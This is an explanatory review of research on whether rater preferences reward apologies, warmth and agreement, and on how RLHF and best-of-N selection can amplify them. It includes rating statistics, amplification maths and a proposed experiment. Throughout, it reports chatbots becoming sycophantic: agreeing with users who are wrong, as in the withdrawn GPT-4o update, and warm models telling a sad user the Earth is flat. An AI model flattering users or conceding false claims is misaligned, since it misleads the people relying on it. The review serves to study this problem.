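Developers train models on raters' choices, though nobody trained a chatbot on the choices of Yazan and colleagues' participants. Some developers have published large sets of preference labels, which researchers can use to check whether the answers raters preferred were warmer, politer or more agreeable than those they rejected.

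The most detailed evidence is about agreeing with users, which is different from apologizing, although chatbots often do both at once, as in "I'm so sorry, you're right, it's $32". Raters seem to slightly prefer agreeable answers, more in some datasets than in others, and in theory training can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency in the chatbot.

### Agreement in three sets of preference labels

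*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared three well-known datasets. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers, judging as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is a public website whose users vote between two answers, usually from different models. For Community Alignment, people in five countries each chose the best of four answers.

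The researchers kept the 41,783 conversations in which the user had made at least one claim. An AI grader then placed each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one. The last column is the "more agreeable" share minus the "less agreeable" share.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
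|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent in Community Alignment. The 59 percent figure is close to the invented 60–40 split between the two tip replies.

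However, these answers weren't matched pairs, so the more agreeable answer may also have been clearer or more complete, especially in Chatbot Arena, where a better model might also be more agreeable. The scale also can't detect regret alone. Both tip replies admit that the first figure was wrong, so they would get the same agreement score. The results are therefore better evidence about apologies that concede a point than about the words "I'm so sorry".

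The grader's mistakes add some uncertainty. On whether an answer agreed when it shouldn't have, it matched human judgments about 92 percent of the time. Deciding which of two answers was more agreeable was harder, and different AI graders gave the same verdict on only 54 to 61 percent of pairs. But the gap was positive in every dataset with every grader. If the graders' mistakes were random, the true gaps are probably larger than the table shows.

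### When the user is wrong

A rater who prefers an answer that agrees with a correct user is doing the job properly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore divided the conversations by whether the user's claim was valid. These are the gaps for some of the groups, in points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
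| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When the user's moral claim was invalid, the preference for agreement largely disappeared in HH-RLHF and reversed slightly in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters, however, favoured agreement most strongly when the user was in the wrong.

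Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. A count of clear failures supports this conclusion. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately in 10.9 percent of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8 percent, a gap of about 2 points. But the rejected answer was about 4 points more likely to have challenged a user who was right. In HH-RLHF, the two gaps were 2.3 and 2.5 points. Much of the raters' apparent preference for agreement was therefore a justified dislike of answers that wrongly contradicted the user.

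If most users in a dataset are right, raters can be justified in preferring answers that agree with the user, but a reward model trained on those preferences may learn to give agreement a high score even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out this risk but didn't train a model on the labels to test it.

Two earlier studies found a similar preference. According to Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Cheng and colleagues, in *ELEPHANT* (2026), compared preferred and rejected answers in four datasets and found more "social sycophancy" in the preferred ones, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the differences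 were small.

All three studies find that raters lean towards answers that agree with the user, but they differ in how they separate this lean from good judgment. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the answer, which suggests that raters favour agreement somewhat beyond what quality justifies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted conversations by whether the user was right, and their results suggest that this unjustified preference is modest in most settings but large in Chatbot Arena's moral disputes.

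Chatbot Arena may be different because its voters judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes ratings favour agreement more, since voters may believe the mistaken claims in their prompts. The dataset also has more users who seem hostile to disagreement, and the preference for agreement was generally stronger in their conversations. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (a gap of −3.5 points).

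Community Alignment has this problem too. Among its US raters, preferred answers were 10.1 points more agreeable when the user had a fact wrong. This is a rough estimate because it comes from only 375 comparisons, or about 125 separate choices.

### Politeness, positive sentiment and "sorry"

An apology is closer to politeness than to agreement, and politeness seems to have had almost no effect on raters' choices in HH-RLHF. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that being the preferred answer had a correlation of −0.007 with politeness markers and 0.017 with positive sentiment. The effect sizes were about −0.01 and 0.03, both far smaller than the 0.2 that psychologists usually call a small effect.

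This is some evidence against a large general reward for pleasant wording, but it doesn't rule out an effect of apologies. The average could be near zero because raters like an apology after a real mistake but dislike one in an unnecessary refusal. The correlations also span answers to thousands of different prompts, so differences between prompts could obscure a preference that would show up in matched pairs.

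Oprea and Bâra also looked at refusals, where apologies are common. Their detector flagged 72 to 73 percent of both preferred and rejected answers as refusals. Such a high rate suggests that it also flagged many answers that weren't refusals, so the result is weak evidence of how raters treat real ones.

Two of the pairs that Oprea and Bâra print show how hard it is to isolate tone in these data. In one, a user asks for pranks with a pen and complains that some of the suggestions have nothing to do with pens. The preferred reply begins "No, sorry!" but offers no remedy and wrongly insists that all the suggestions involve a pen. The rejected reply suggests using a pen as a zipper, which makes no sense, so the rater may have picked the less confusing answer.

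In the other pair, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel much better. The rejected reply expressed pleasure that the user was "enjoying" the alcohol. The preferred reply suggested that the user might be drinking to cope with stress, and recommended deep breaths or mindfulness instead. The rater chose concern with some useful advice over cheerful approval. A program that counted only positive words could easily score the rejected reply as warmer.

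To measure the effect of apologies directly, researchers would need preference labels for answers coded for apologies. The experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues comes closest, although every reply in it included an apology. About 16 percent of the reasons participants gave for choosing an explanatory apology mentioned its human-like empathy, although that reply differed from the others by explaining the cause. An explanation may therefore make a chatbot seem kinder, just as kindness may make it seem more competent.

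### How a small preference can grow

A small preference among raters can have a large effect on a chatbot trained on their choices. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens for sycophancy. Their argument applies equally to any feature that an answer either has or lacks, including an apology.

Their mean-gap condition concerns a prompt in which the user has made a mistake. It compares the reward model's average scores for two groups of answers, those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Both groups come from the model before this stage of training. A small amount of training makes agreement more common if the agreeing answers have the higher average, and rarer if the corrections do.

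Agreement can win most of the comparisons and still have a lower average score than correction. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine out of ten corrections 60 percent of the time, but the tenth correction beats it 99 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of all comparisons, yet the corrections have the higher average score, because the Bradley–Terry model gives the tenth one a very high score.

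The condition also holds only for a small amount of training. Longer or stronger training gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers. A few agreeing answers with extremely high scores could then make agreement more common even if the average agreeing answer scored badly.

For the two tip replies, the calculation is simpler because they differ only in the apology. Suppose raters choose the apologetic version 55.6 percent of the time, which is about what a small effect (d = 0.2) would produce. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores is

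$$\ln\frac{0.5562}{0.4438}\approx0.226$$

Training raises the chatbot's scores but also penalizes it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. A number called β sets the strength of this penalty, and a smaller β allows more change. (Shapira and colleagues define β the other way up, so 0.1 here is 10 in their paper.) If training finds the best balance between score and penalty, then

$$\text{new share}\propto\text{old share}\times e^{\text{reward gap}/\beta}$$

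Suppose the chatbot apologizes in 20 percent of its replies before training, and β is 0.1. The odds of an apology start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Training multiplies them by $e^{2.26}$, or about 9.6, which raises the odds to 2.4, so about 70 percent of replies now contain an apology.

The multiplier is so large because training in effect applies the raters' preference repeatedly. A win rate of 55.6 percent means odds of about 1.25 to 1. With β at 1, training would multiply the old odds by 1.25 once. With β at 0.1, it does so ten times over. This table gives the share of apologetic replies after training for different win rates and values of β, starting from 20 percent each time:

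| Win rate of the apologetic version | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 22% | 31% | 45% | 73% |
| 55.6% | 24% | 44% | 70% | 96% |
| 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% | more than 99% |

These figures assume that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly and that training continues until it reaches the best balance. In practice, developers may stop earlier or add other rewards. The figures also assume that an apology adds the same amount to the score of every reply, and that apologetic replies are otherwise no better or worse than plain ones. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. If a developer doubled every score, β would also have to double to keep the result the same.

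The 20 percent must also be the share of replies to each prompt that contain an apology. If the chatbot always apologized for one prompt in five and never for the others, training would change nothing, because no prompt would have replies both with and without an apology to compare. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about facts, that training has nothing to amplify if a model gives the same answer whatever the user believes.

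Training can make a chatbot apologize more often without making it wrong more often. In the earlier example, a correct answer scored 2 points above a wrong one. With β at 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds of a correct answer by nearly 500 million, so wrong answers would almost disappear and the chatbot would apologize while giving the right figure. The risk of more mistakes is greater when the reward model doesn't reliably score right answers above wrong ones, or when an apology usually comes with a concession the user doesn't deserve.

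### Growth in actual models

Shapira and colleagues tested the mean-gap condition with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The corrections usually had the higher average score, but the agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

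They then used a simple method called best-of-N, in which a model writes several replies to a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest score. With more replies to choose from, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model scored it higher and less common on the others, as the condition predicts.

Best-of-N selection could make apologies much more common. If one reply in five contains an apology, and an apology is the only thing that raises a reply's score, the highest-scoring of four replies will contain an apology 59 percent of the time. Real replies differ in many other ways, so the increase would usually be smaller.

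Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked growth during training, using an AI judge instead of human raters. They began with 20 values they expected to encourage sycophancy, including empathy, courtesy and supportiveness. For each value, an AI model wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. The researchers then trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under each set and tested the copies on 3,328 messages designed to invite sycophancy.

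After 1,000 training steps, the copies whose judges emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 percent for copies trained on the opposite instructions and 37.9 percent for copies with a neutral judge. The difference between the first two groups grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. This growth is far smaller than the jump from 20 to 70 percent in the calculation, which assumes that training has run its full course.

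The wording of the judge's instructions seems to have mattered more than kindness itself. Supportiveness had the largest difference, 6.0 points, and its instructions told the judge to reward answers that "validate their views". The instructions for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. Empathy was not among the five values with the largest differences. Its instructions asked the judge to reward validating the user's feelings, and a model can recognize that a user is upset about a bill without accepting the user's arithmetic.

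For empathy, as for every other value, the copy trained under the emphasized instructions agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. But the counterpart, whose judge was told to put accuracy before empathy, still did so more often than the average for the neutral judge, so that instruction didn't reduce the problem in this run. The researchers had picked these values because they looked risky. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

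A model can also learn to overuse apologies without being trained on ratings. *SaFeRDialogues* (2021) describes chatbots trained on examples of people responding gracefully after someone objects to what they have said. The words "I'm sorry, I" appeared in only 2 percent of the human responses, but they appeared in all five of one chatbot's most common replies, which made up 85 percent of its responses to complaints. The chatbot was trained to imitate people, and it settled on a few safe phrases. A developer whose chatbot apologizes too often therefore can't assume that raters are the cause.

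Apologies also spread to conversations where nobody had complained. In one test of ordinary small talk, a quarter of the replies contained "sorry", and only 40 percent of those made sense in context. This early chatbot was much weaker than current ones, but the result shows how a model can come to overuse a phrase that people use only occasionally.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals, which record how people react to an answer when they first read it. A user may approve of an answer that praises a business plan, then regret following it a month later.

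This is the best-known case of people's feedback apparently making a deployed chatbot worse, and it fits the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe. But the evidence is one company's diagnosis of a single update, not a controlled experiment. The case also concerned flattery and agreement, so it doesn't show that feedback rewarded apologies.

### Do warmer models make more mistakes?

Training may add warmth or agreement that nobody needs. Learning to sound warm may also make a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature.

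They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts unchanged. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

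The warm versions made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.) Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) give an example in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, the university's announcement. When a user asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, the original model said yes, while the warm one replied that there were "lots of differing opinions".

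The difference was largest when the user suggested a wrong answer (11 points) or expressed sadness (11.9 points). In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The warm reply expresses sympathy, then tells the user they are right. A rater would need to judge the sympathy separately from the agreement with a false claim.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether any change of style would have reduced accuracy as much. They trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models made about as many mistakes as the originals, and sometimes fewer. The warm models gave shorter replies than the originals, but adjusting for length only reduced the average difference from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing the original models to be warm, without further training, also lowered accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less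 consistent.

This training taught the models to imitate warm replies and used no human preferences, so the experiment can't show that raters cause the problem. It does show what could go wrong if raters' preferences made a model much warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that raters may have taught the original models to put harmony before honesty, and that training for warmth then brought this out.

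### The case that warmth is not to blame

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. Training a finished model on new conversations can make it forget things, whatever their tone. They argued that the fair comparison is with a model trained on the same kind of conversations but with unaltered replies.

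They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One copy of each learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. Three of their tests, on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, use the same question sets as the Nature paper. Averaging their published scores on those three gives these changes from the untrained model, in percentage points:

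| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek | −9.0 | −5.3 |

Across the three models, scores fell by about 6 points with or without the warm rewriting, so most of the accuracy lost in small models seems to come from the additional training, not the warmth.

That doesn't explain why cold training left accuracy intact in the Nature paper. Model size may be part of the reason. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on GPT-4o and models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, which may forget less than the small ones Shi and colleagues used. In the Nature study, only the smallest model's score fell on a separate multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The larger models also trained on about a tenth as many conversations as Shi's models.

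The form of the questions may also matter. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the misconception and medical questions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues graded written replies. Warmth might have little effect on which fixed option a model chooses but still lead it to hedge or give way when it writes to a person. On the general-knowledge questions, which needed a written answer in both studies, training on warm rewrites hurt performance more than training on the original replies in two of Shi and colleagues' three models.

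Some of their other results also suggest that warmth itself is partly to blame. When they gave GPT-4o mini the warm instructions from the Nature study, without any training, its general-knowledge score fell from 73 to 62 percent. Instructing it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts avoided the loss. In another experiment, they trained models on examples closer to the test questions, which prevented most of the forgetting. Warm training still lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Training that matched the tone to the subject left every model more honest than uniformly warm training did.

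Shi and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment that is closer to the situation with raters, because it rewarded a model for empathy instead of giving it warm replies to copy. The reward also included terms for length and general quality. The model became more empathetic and slightly more sycophantic, and its factual recall and honesty declined. This was a single run with one small model, so the size of the effect could easily change in a repeat.

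## How much of the effect should carry over to paid raters?

How much training amplifies a preference for apologies depends on how strong that preference is among the people who supply the labels. No published study appears to have measured the preference by showing trained raters matching replies with and without an apology. The closest evidence comes from customers, patients and chatbot users. Customers and patients differ from raters in at least six ways, and the last column of the table below shows how each difference should change an apology's effect.

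| | Complaining customer | Harmed patient | Paid rater | Expected effect on raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed? | The customer | The patient or a relative | The user, if anyone | Similar (experiments on human offenders; inference for chatbots) |
| Is a remedy present? | Sometimes | Rarely a full one | Often, as the corrected answer | Weaker when the answer is right (experiments on human offenders; inference for chatbots) |
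| What is at stake? | Money and time | Health, income, perhaps a legal claim | Pay for the task | Stronger (inference) |
| Singly or side by side? | Singly | Singly | Usually side by side | Stronger between equal answers, weaker where comparing exposes an error (inference from other judgments) |
| Apologies seen in a day | Usually one | Usually one | Possibly dozens | Probably weaker (inference) |
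| What is the judge asked? | Are you satisfied? Will you return? | Do you trust the doctor? Would you sue? | Which answer is better under the guidelines? | Weaker (inference) |

### Judging someone else's trouble

An apology can affect people who weren't harmed. *Feeling Bad and Doing Good* reports five experiments with 938 people, in which unharmed observers found offenders more forgivable if they repented, and also if they made amends.

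Observers may respond less favourably to apologies than recipients do, though. Risen and Gilovich tested their prediction about forced apologies by staging an offence. Observers distinguished forced apologies from free ones, but recipients did not. Their later experiments suggest this was because recipients wanted to look good and feel good about themselves, and were more constrained by social scripts than observers were. If raters regard a chatbot's "I'm so sorry" as a forced apology, they may give it less credit than a wronged person would.

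That gap could be small for chatbots. Hashimoto and Karasawa (2016), in *When and by Whom Are Apologies Considered?*, gave 116 Japanese students stories about a classmate who injured someone by accident and a group member who didn't do their share of the work. Students who imagined themselves as the victim overlooked an apology's insincerity only when they had a continuing relationship with the offender. Without one, their forgiveness rose from 3.57 to 5.21 on a seven-point scale when the apology was sincere, a rise at least as large as observers showed. A chatbot user has no friendship to protect, so there is little reason to expect raters to respond differently just because they are outsiders.

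### When the remedy is there to see

The presence of a remedy should matter more. Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk*, paid 100 Americans $4.41 each to read 16 short stories about prejudice and judge how the offender responded. In one, a famous musician has underpaid the only technician of colour on her staff. She apologizes, makes up the lost wages and corrects the pay, does both, or does neither. Participants scored the quality of each response from 0 to 6:

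| | No reparation | Reparation |
|---|---|---|
| No apology | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Apology | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The apology added about 1.3 points when the offender offered nothing else, but only about 0.45 when there was also a remedy. That score covered sincerity and forgiveness as well as effectiveness. In a second experiment with 100 more people, Szanton and colleagues measured the response's impact separately, meaning whether it was effective, would make a difference and cost the offender money. The apology added 0.9 points to the impact score without a remedy and 0.2 with one, and the 0.2 difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

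For a rater, the remedy is the corrected answer. "I'm so sorry" should therefore add less to a reply that gives the correct tip amount than to one that gives no amount. But a wrong amount also looks like a remedy to a rater who doesn't check it.

Even the larger numbers probably overstate the effect of regret alone. In the version where the musician neither apologizes nor pays, she spends the month planning her tour, so participants were comparing an apology with ignoring the problem. When she does apologize, she also accepts full responsibility and says what she did wrong. Both tip replies admit the error, so they differ only in whether they express regret.

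The experiments also give a small hint that apologies get credit they haven't earned. In the second experiment, participants rated the original harm as slightly less severe and intentional after an apology without reparation (3.8 against 4.1), although the apology couldn't have changed what had happened. In the first, the apology had no significant effect on this rating.

### Little to lose by being charmed

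The Uber paper suggests that apologies affect customers' ratings more than their spending because customers give up little by leaving a good rating. If so, paid raters should be at least as easy to sway, since a rater who chooses the apologetic reply about the tip just moves on to the next task.

Raters have some reason to be careful, because developers check their work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use remembered details about a person, discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Such checks catch people who aren't reading, but a rater who reads every word and likes apologies would still pass.

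### One at a time or side by side

Customers and patients usually judge one apology, while raters usually compare two answers. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), a review of this difference, describes an experiment in which participants decided how much to pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more ($33,200 against $31,200). Among people who saw only one, the candidate with better grades got higher offers ($32,700 against $26,800).

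Hsee and colleagues conclude that side-by-side comparison gives more weight to qualities that are hard to judge in isolation. A programmer's grades are easy to judge alone, for example, but few people know whether having written 70 programs is a lot until they see someone who has written 10. Courtesy is easy to recognize in a single reply, but accuracy often isn't. A rater who can't do the sum may doubt an answer of $32 only after seeing that the other reply gives $36. When answers disagree, then, comparison should shift attention from tone to accuracy.

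When the answers agree, comparing them exposes no error, and the apology may be the only visible difference. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, studied AI judges that were supposed to assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions. When the answers were equally good and differed only in style, judges who scored them one at a time gave them identical scores in 85 to 93 percent of cases. When the same judges compared the answers directly, they called a tie only 2 to 7 percent of the time.

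In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues took the answer a judge had liked less and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35 percent of side-by-side preferences and 9 percent of preferences based on single scores. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports that AI judges of speech had more consistent preferences about emotional delivery in direct comparisons.

People may not behave like these AI judges, but their comparisons also reflect differences that don't show up in their separate scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset for which raters first scored each answer out of five and then had to choose between the two. When both answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5 percent of cases. Some of those preferences no doubt reflect real differences in quality too small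 for a five-point scale, but others could reflect tone.

### Many apologies and a list of criteria

A rater may read more apologies in a day than most customers get in a year, so each one could have less effect. Szanton and colleagues cite research in which people who had been reminded how common public apologies have become were less likely to find one satisfying but more likely to expect one. Raters who expect "I'm so sorry" might hardly notice it but still find a reply without it curt, in which case they would still rate the apologetic reply higher.

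The question raters are asked should weaken the effect more reliably. The guidelines for Wang and colleagues' raters ranked following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and did not list courtesy. Raters were supposed to search the internet when unsure of a fact, prefer answers that pushed back on a false premise, and penalize irrelevant extra text. A rater who followed these rules would have no reason to reward "I'm so sorry" and might mark it down as padding.

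Many guidelines are looser. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether ratings reflect real preferences, points out that if they ask only which answer is more "helpful", one rater may take that to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. The second rater could favour apologies every time, so repeating the task wouldn't reveal that they were answering a different question.

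### Players, voters and experts

Some raters play the user, as the crowdworkers behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset did. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) describes outside annotators with similar instructions, who judged each dialogue as if they had been the user. These raters have to imagine the user's annoyance at a wrong figure. The easiest way to do this is to assume the user wants what people generally want after a mistake, which includes an apology. These raters should therefore show the most consistent preference for apologies, though no study has tested this.

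Users who vote, as on Chatbot Arena, have had the trouble themselves and have no guidelines, so their reactions could be stronger but less uniform. Some will appreciate the regret, while others will find it irritating, as customers did when a service chatbot mirrored their frustration. If these reactions cancel out, voters would show a smaller average effect than raters who only imagine being annoyed.

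Experts who check correctness should show the smallest effect, because once they have worked out the answer, they learn nothing more from an apology. But they can't stand in for users on everything, because an expert can judge whether a tip is right without knowing whether the user welcomed the apology. In *Substance over Style* (2025), users, experts and an AI rater scored the same chats with coaching chatbots on 19 questions. Users and experts agreed with each other better than either did with the AI rater, but agreement was only low to moderate. It was lowest on the questions about motivational interviewing, a style of coaching that helps people find their own reasons to change.

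The effect should be largest for a rater who plays the user and compares two replies that look equally good, with no practical way to check them and no option to call a tie. It is more likely to appear in ratings of a report on a failed file conversion than of a restaurant bill. Raters are least consistent when the choice is close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer 74 percent of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 59 percent if they had called it slightly better. A few words of regret could easily change a choice that is so close to chance.

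### From an effect size to a win rate

Experiments on apologies usually report an effect size, while preference labels give a win rate. To convert one into the other, suppose that a rater's impression of each reply varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The apology raises the average impression by $d\sigma$, and the rater chooses whichever reply makes the better impression at the time. If the two impressions vary independently, the difference between them has an average of $d\sigma$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The probability that the apologetic reply wins is then

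$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For $d = 0.2$ this is $\Phi(0.141)$, or 55.6 percent. The table applies the same formula to Szanton and colleagues' results.

| Effect of adding an apology | d | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative small effect | 0.20 | 55.6% |
| Quality of the response, no reparation | 0.97 | 75% |
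| Quality of the response, with reparation | 0.34 | 60% |
| Impact of the response, no reparation | 0.45 | 62% |
| Impact of the response, with reparation | 0.10 | 53% |

Nobody has measured the effect in raters, so 0.2 is only an illustration. It is a sensible effect to plan an experiment around because it lies between the two rows with reparation, which are the closest to a comparison of correct tip replies.

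Independence is the weakest assumption. Both tip replies contain the same arithmetic, so a rater who judges it generously will be generous to both. If the two impressions correlate at $\rho$, the formula becomes $\Phi\big(d/\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}\big)$. At $d = 0.2$, a correlation of 0.5 gives a win rate of 58 percent, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 67 percent. A difference that is barely visible in separate scores can therefore decide many direct comparisons.

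A win rate can also rise before the labels reach the reward model, because filtering for agreement removes random noise but strengthens any preference the raters share. Wang and colleagues collected several judgments of each pair, averaged the three most similar and discarded the pair if the average rounded to zero. If three raters each have only a slight preference, a two-to-one split rounds to zero, so only unanimous verdicts remain. Suppose each rater independently picks the apologetic reply 55.6 percent of the time. All three then pick it in 17 percent of cases and all three reject it in 9 percent, so it wins 66 percent of the remaining labels.

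### An experiment that would settle the matter

The closest existing test on people used flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to make answers more flattering, for example by adding "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" People chose the flattering version about 50 percent of the time, but there were only 100 pairs, each decided by a majority of three people. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the true rate could be 55.6 percent. AI evaluators chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, which is a good reason not to use them in place of people in an experiment on apologies.

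A direct test would start with conversations in which the chatbot has already made a mistake and the user has objected. The researchers would then write six versions of the next reply:

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm so sorry. The figure I gave was wrong. It should be $36." | "I'm so sorry. The figure I gave was wrong. It should be $38." |
| Neutral sentence | "About that tip. The figure I gave was wrong. It should be $36." | "About that tip. The figure I gave was wrong. It should be $38." |
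| Nothing added | "The figure I gave was wrong. It should be $36." | "The figure I gave was wrong. It should be $38." |

Comparing the apology with the neutral sentence isolates the effect of regret, because the two replies otherwise match in length and content. Comparing the neutral sentence with no added sentence shows whether raters reward a longer reply regardless of what it says. Running both comparisons on right and wrong answers shows whether an apology raises ratings more when the answer is wrong.

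The researchers can easily add a three-word sentence by hand. For longer apologies, they could use a method from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who had an AI model rewrite an answer to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewritten versions. They did this because the model may also change other wording when it adds the feature.

The prompts should range from sums that anyone can check to reports that raters must take on trust. Raters should see each conversation only once, among many unrelated tasks, so that they don't guess the purpose. The order of the replies should be random, because Wang and colleagues' raters preferred the second answer in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. Half of the raters could be allowed to choose a tie, to show whether the apology matters only when they otherwise find the replies equally good. Asking for a separate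 accuracy score would test for a halo effect.

The six versions also make it possible to calculate how much correctness an apology can offset. Some raters would compare an apologetic wrong answer with a plain right one, and the Bradley–Terry model would then be fitted to all the choices at once:

$$r = c\cdot\text{correct} + a\cdot\text{apology} + s\cdot\text{extra sentence}$$

Here "correct" and "apology" are each 1 or 0, and "extra sentence" is 1 for either the apology or the neutral sentence. The ratio $a/c$ is the share of the gap between right and wrong answers that the apology makes up. In the earlier examples, $c$ is 2 and $a$ is about 0.23, so the apology makes up about a ninth of the gap.

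An effect equal to a ninth of that of a correct tip is hard to interpret, so it would help to include tasks that a chatbot can get partly right. Tripathi and colleagues made answers that broke one, two or three instructions. The file conversion task could likewise have versions with 12, 11, 10 or 9 files finished. If each missing file lowered the score by 0.15, an apology that raised it by 0.23 would make up for about one and a half missing files. Developers could then judge whether the effect was large enough to matter.

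### How many comparisons it needs

Suppose the researchers accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55.6 percent. The number of independent comparisons they need is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\times\sqrt{0.556\times0.444}}{0.556-0.5}\right)^2\approx 620$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. The square root and the 0.5 are the standard deviations of a single choice with and without the effect. Halving the gap between the win rate and 50 percent roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

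The 620 comparisons include only those in which the rater picks a winner. If half of all comparisons end in ties, the researchers need about 1,240. Showing that apologies help wrong answers more than right ones takes even more. If the win rate were 55.6 percent for wrong answers and 50 percent for right ones, detecting the difference would take about 1,240 comparisons of each kind.

Repeated judgments by the same rater raise the number because they aren't independent. A win rate of 55.6 percent could mean that everyone leans slightly towards apologies. It could also mean that one rater in nine always chooses them and the rest choose at random. In the second case, twenty choices by a devoted fan of apologies reveal little more than one. The usual correction multiplies the required number by

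$$1+(m-1)\rho_r$$

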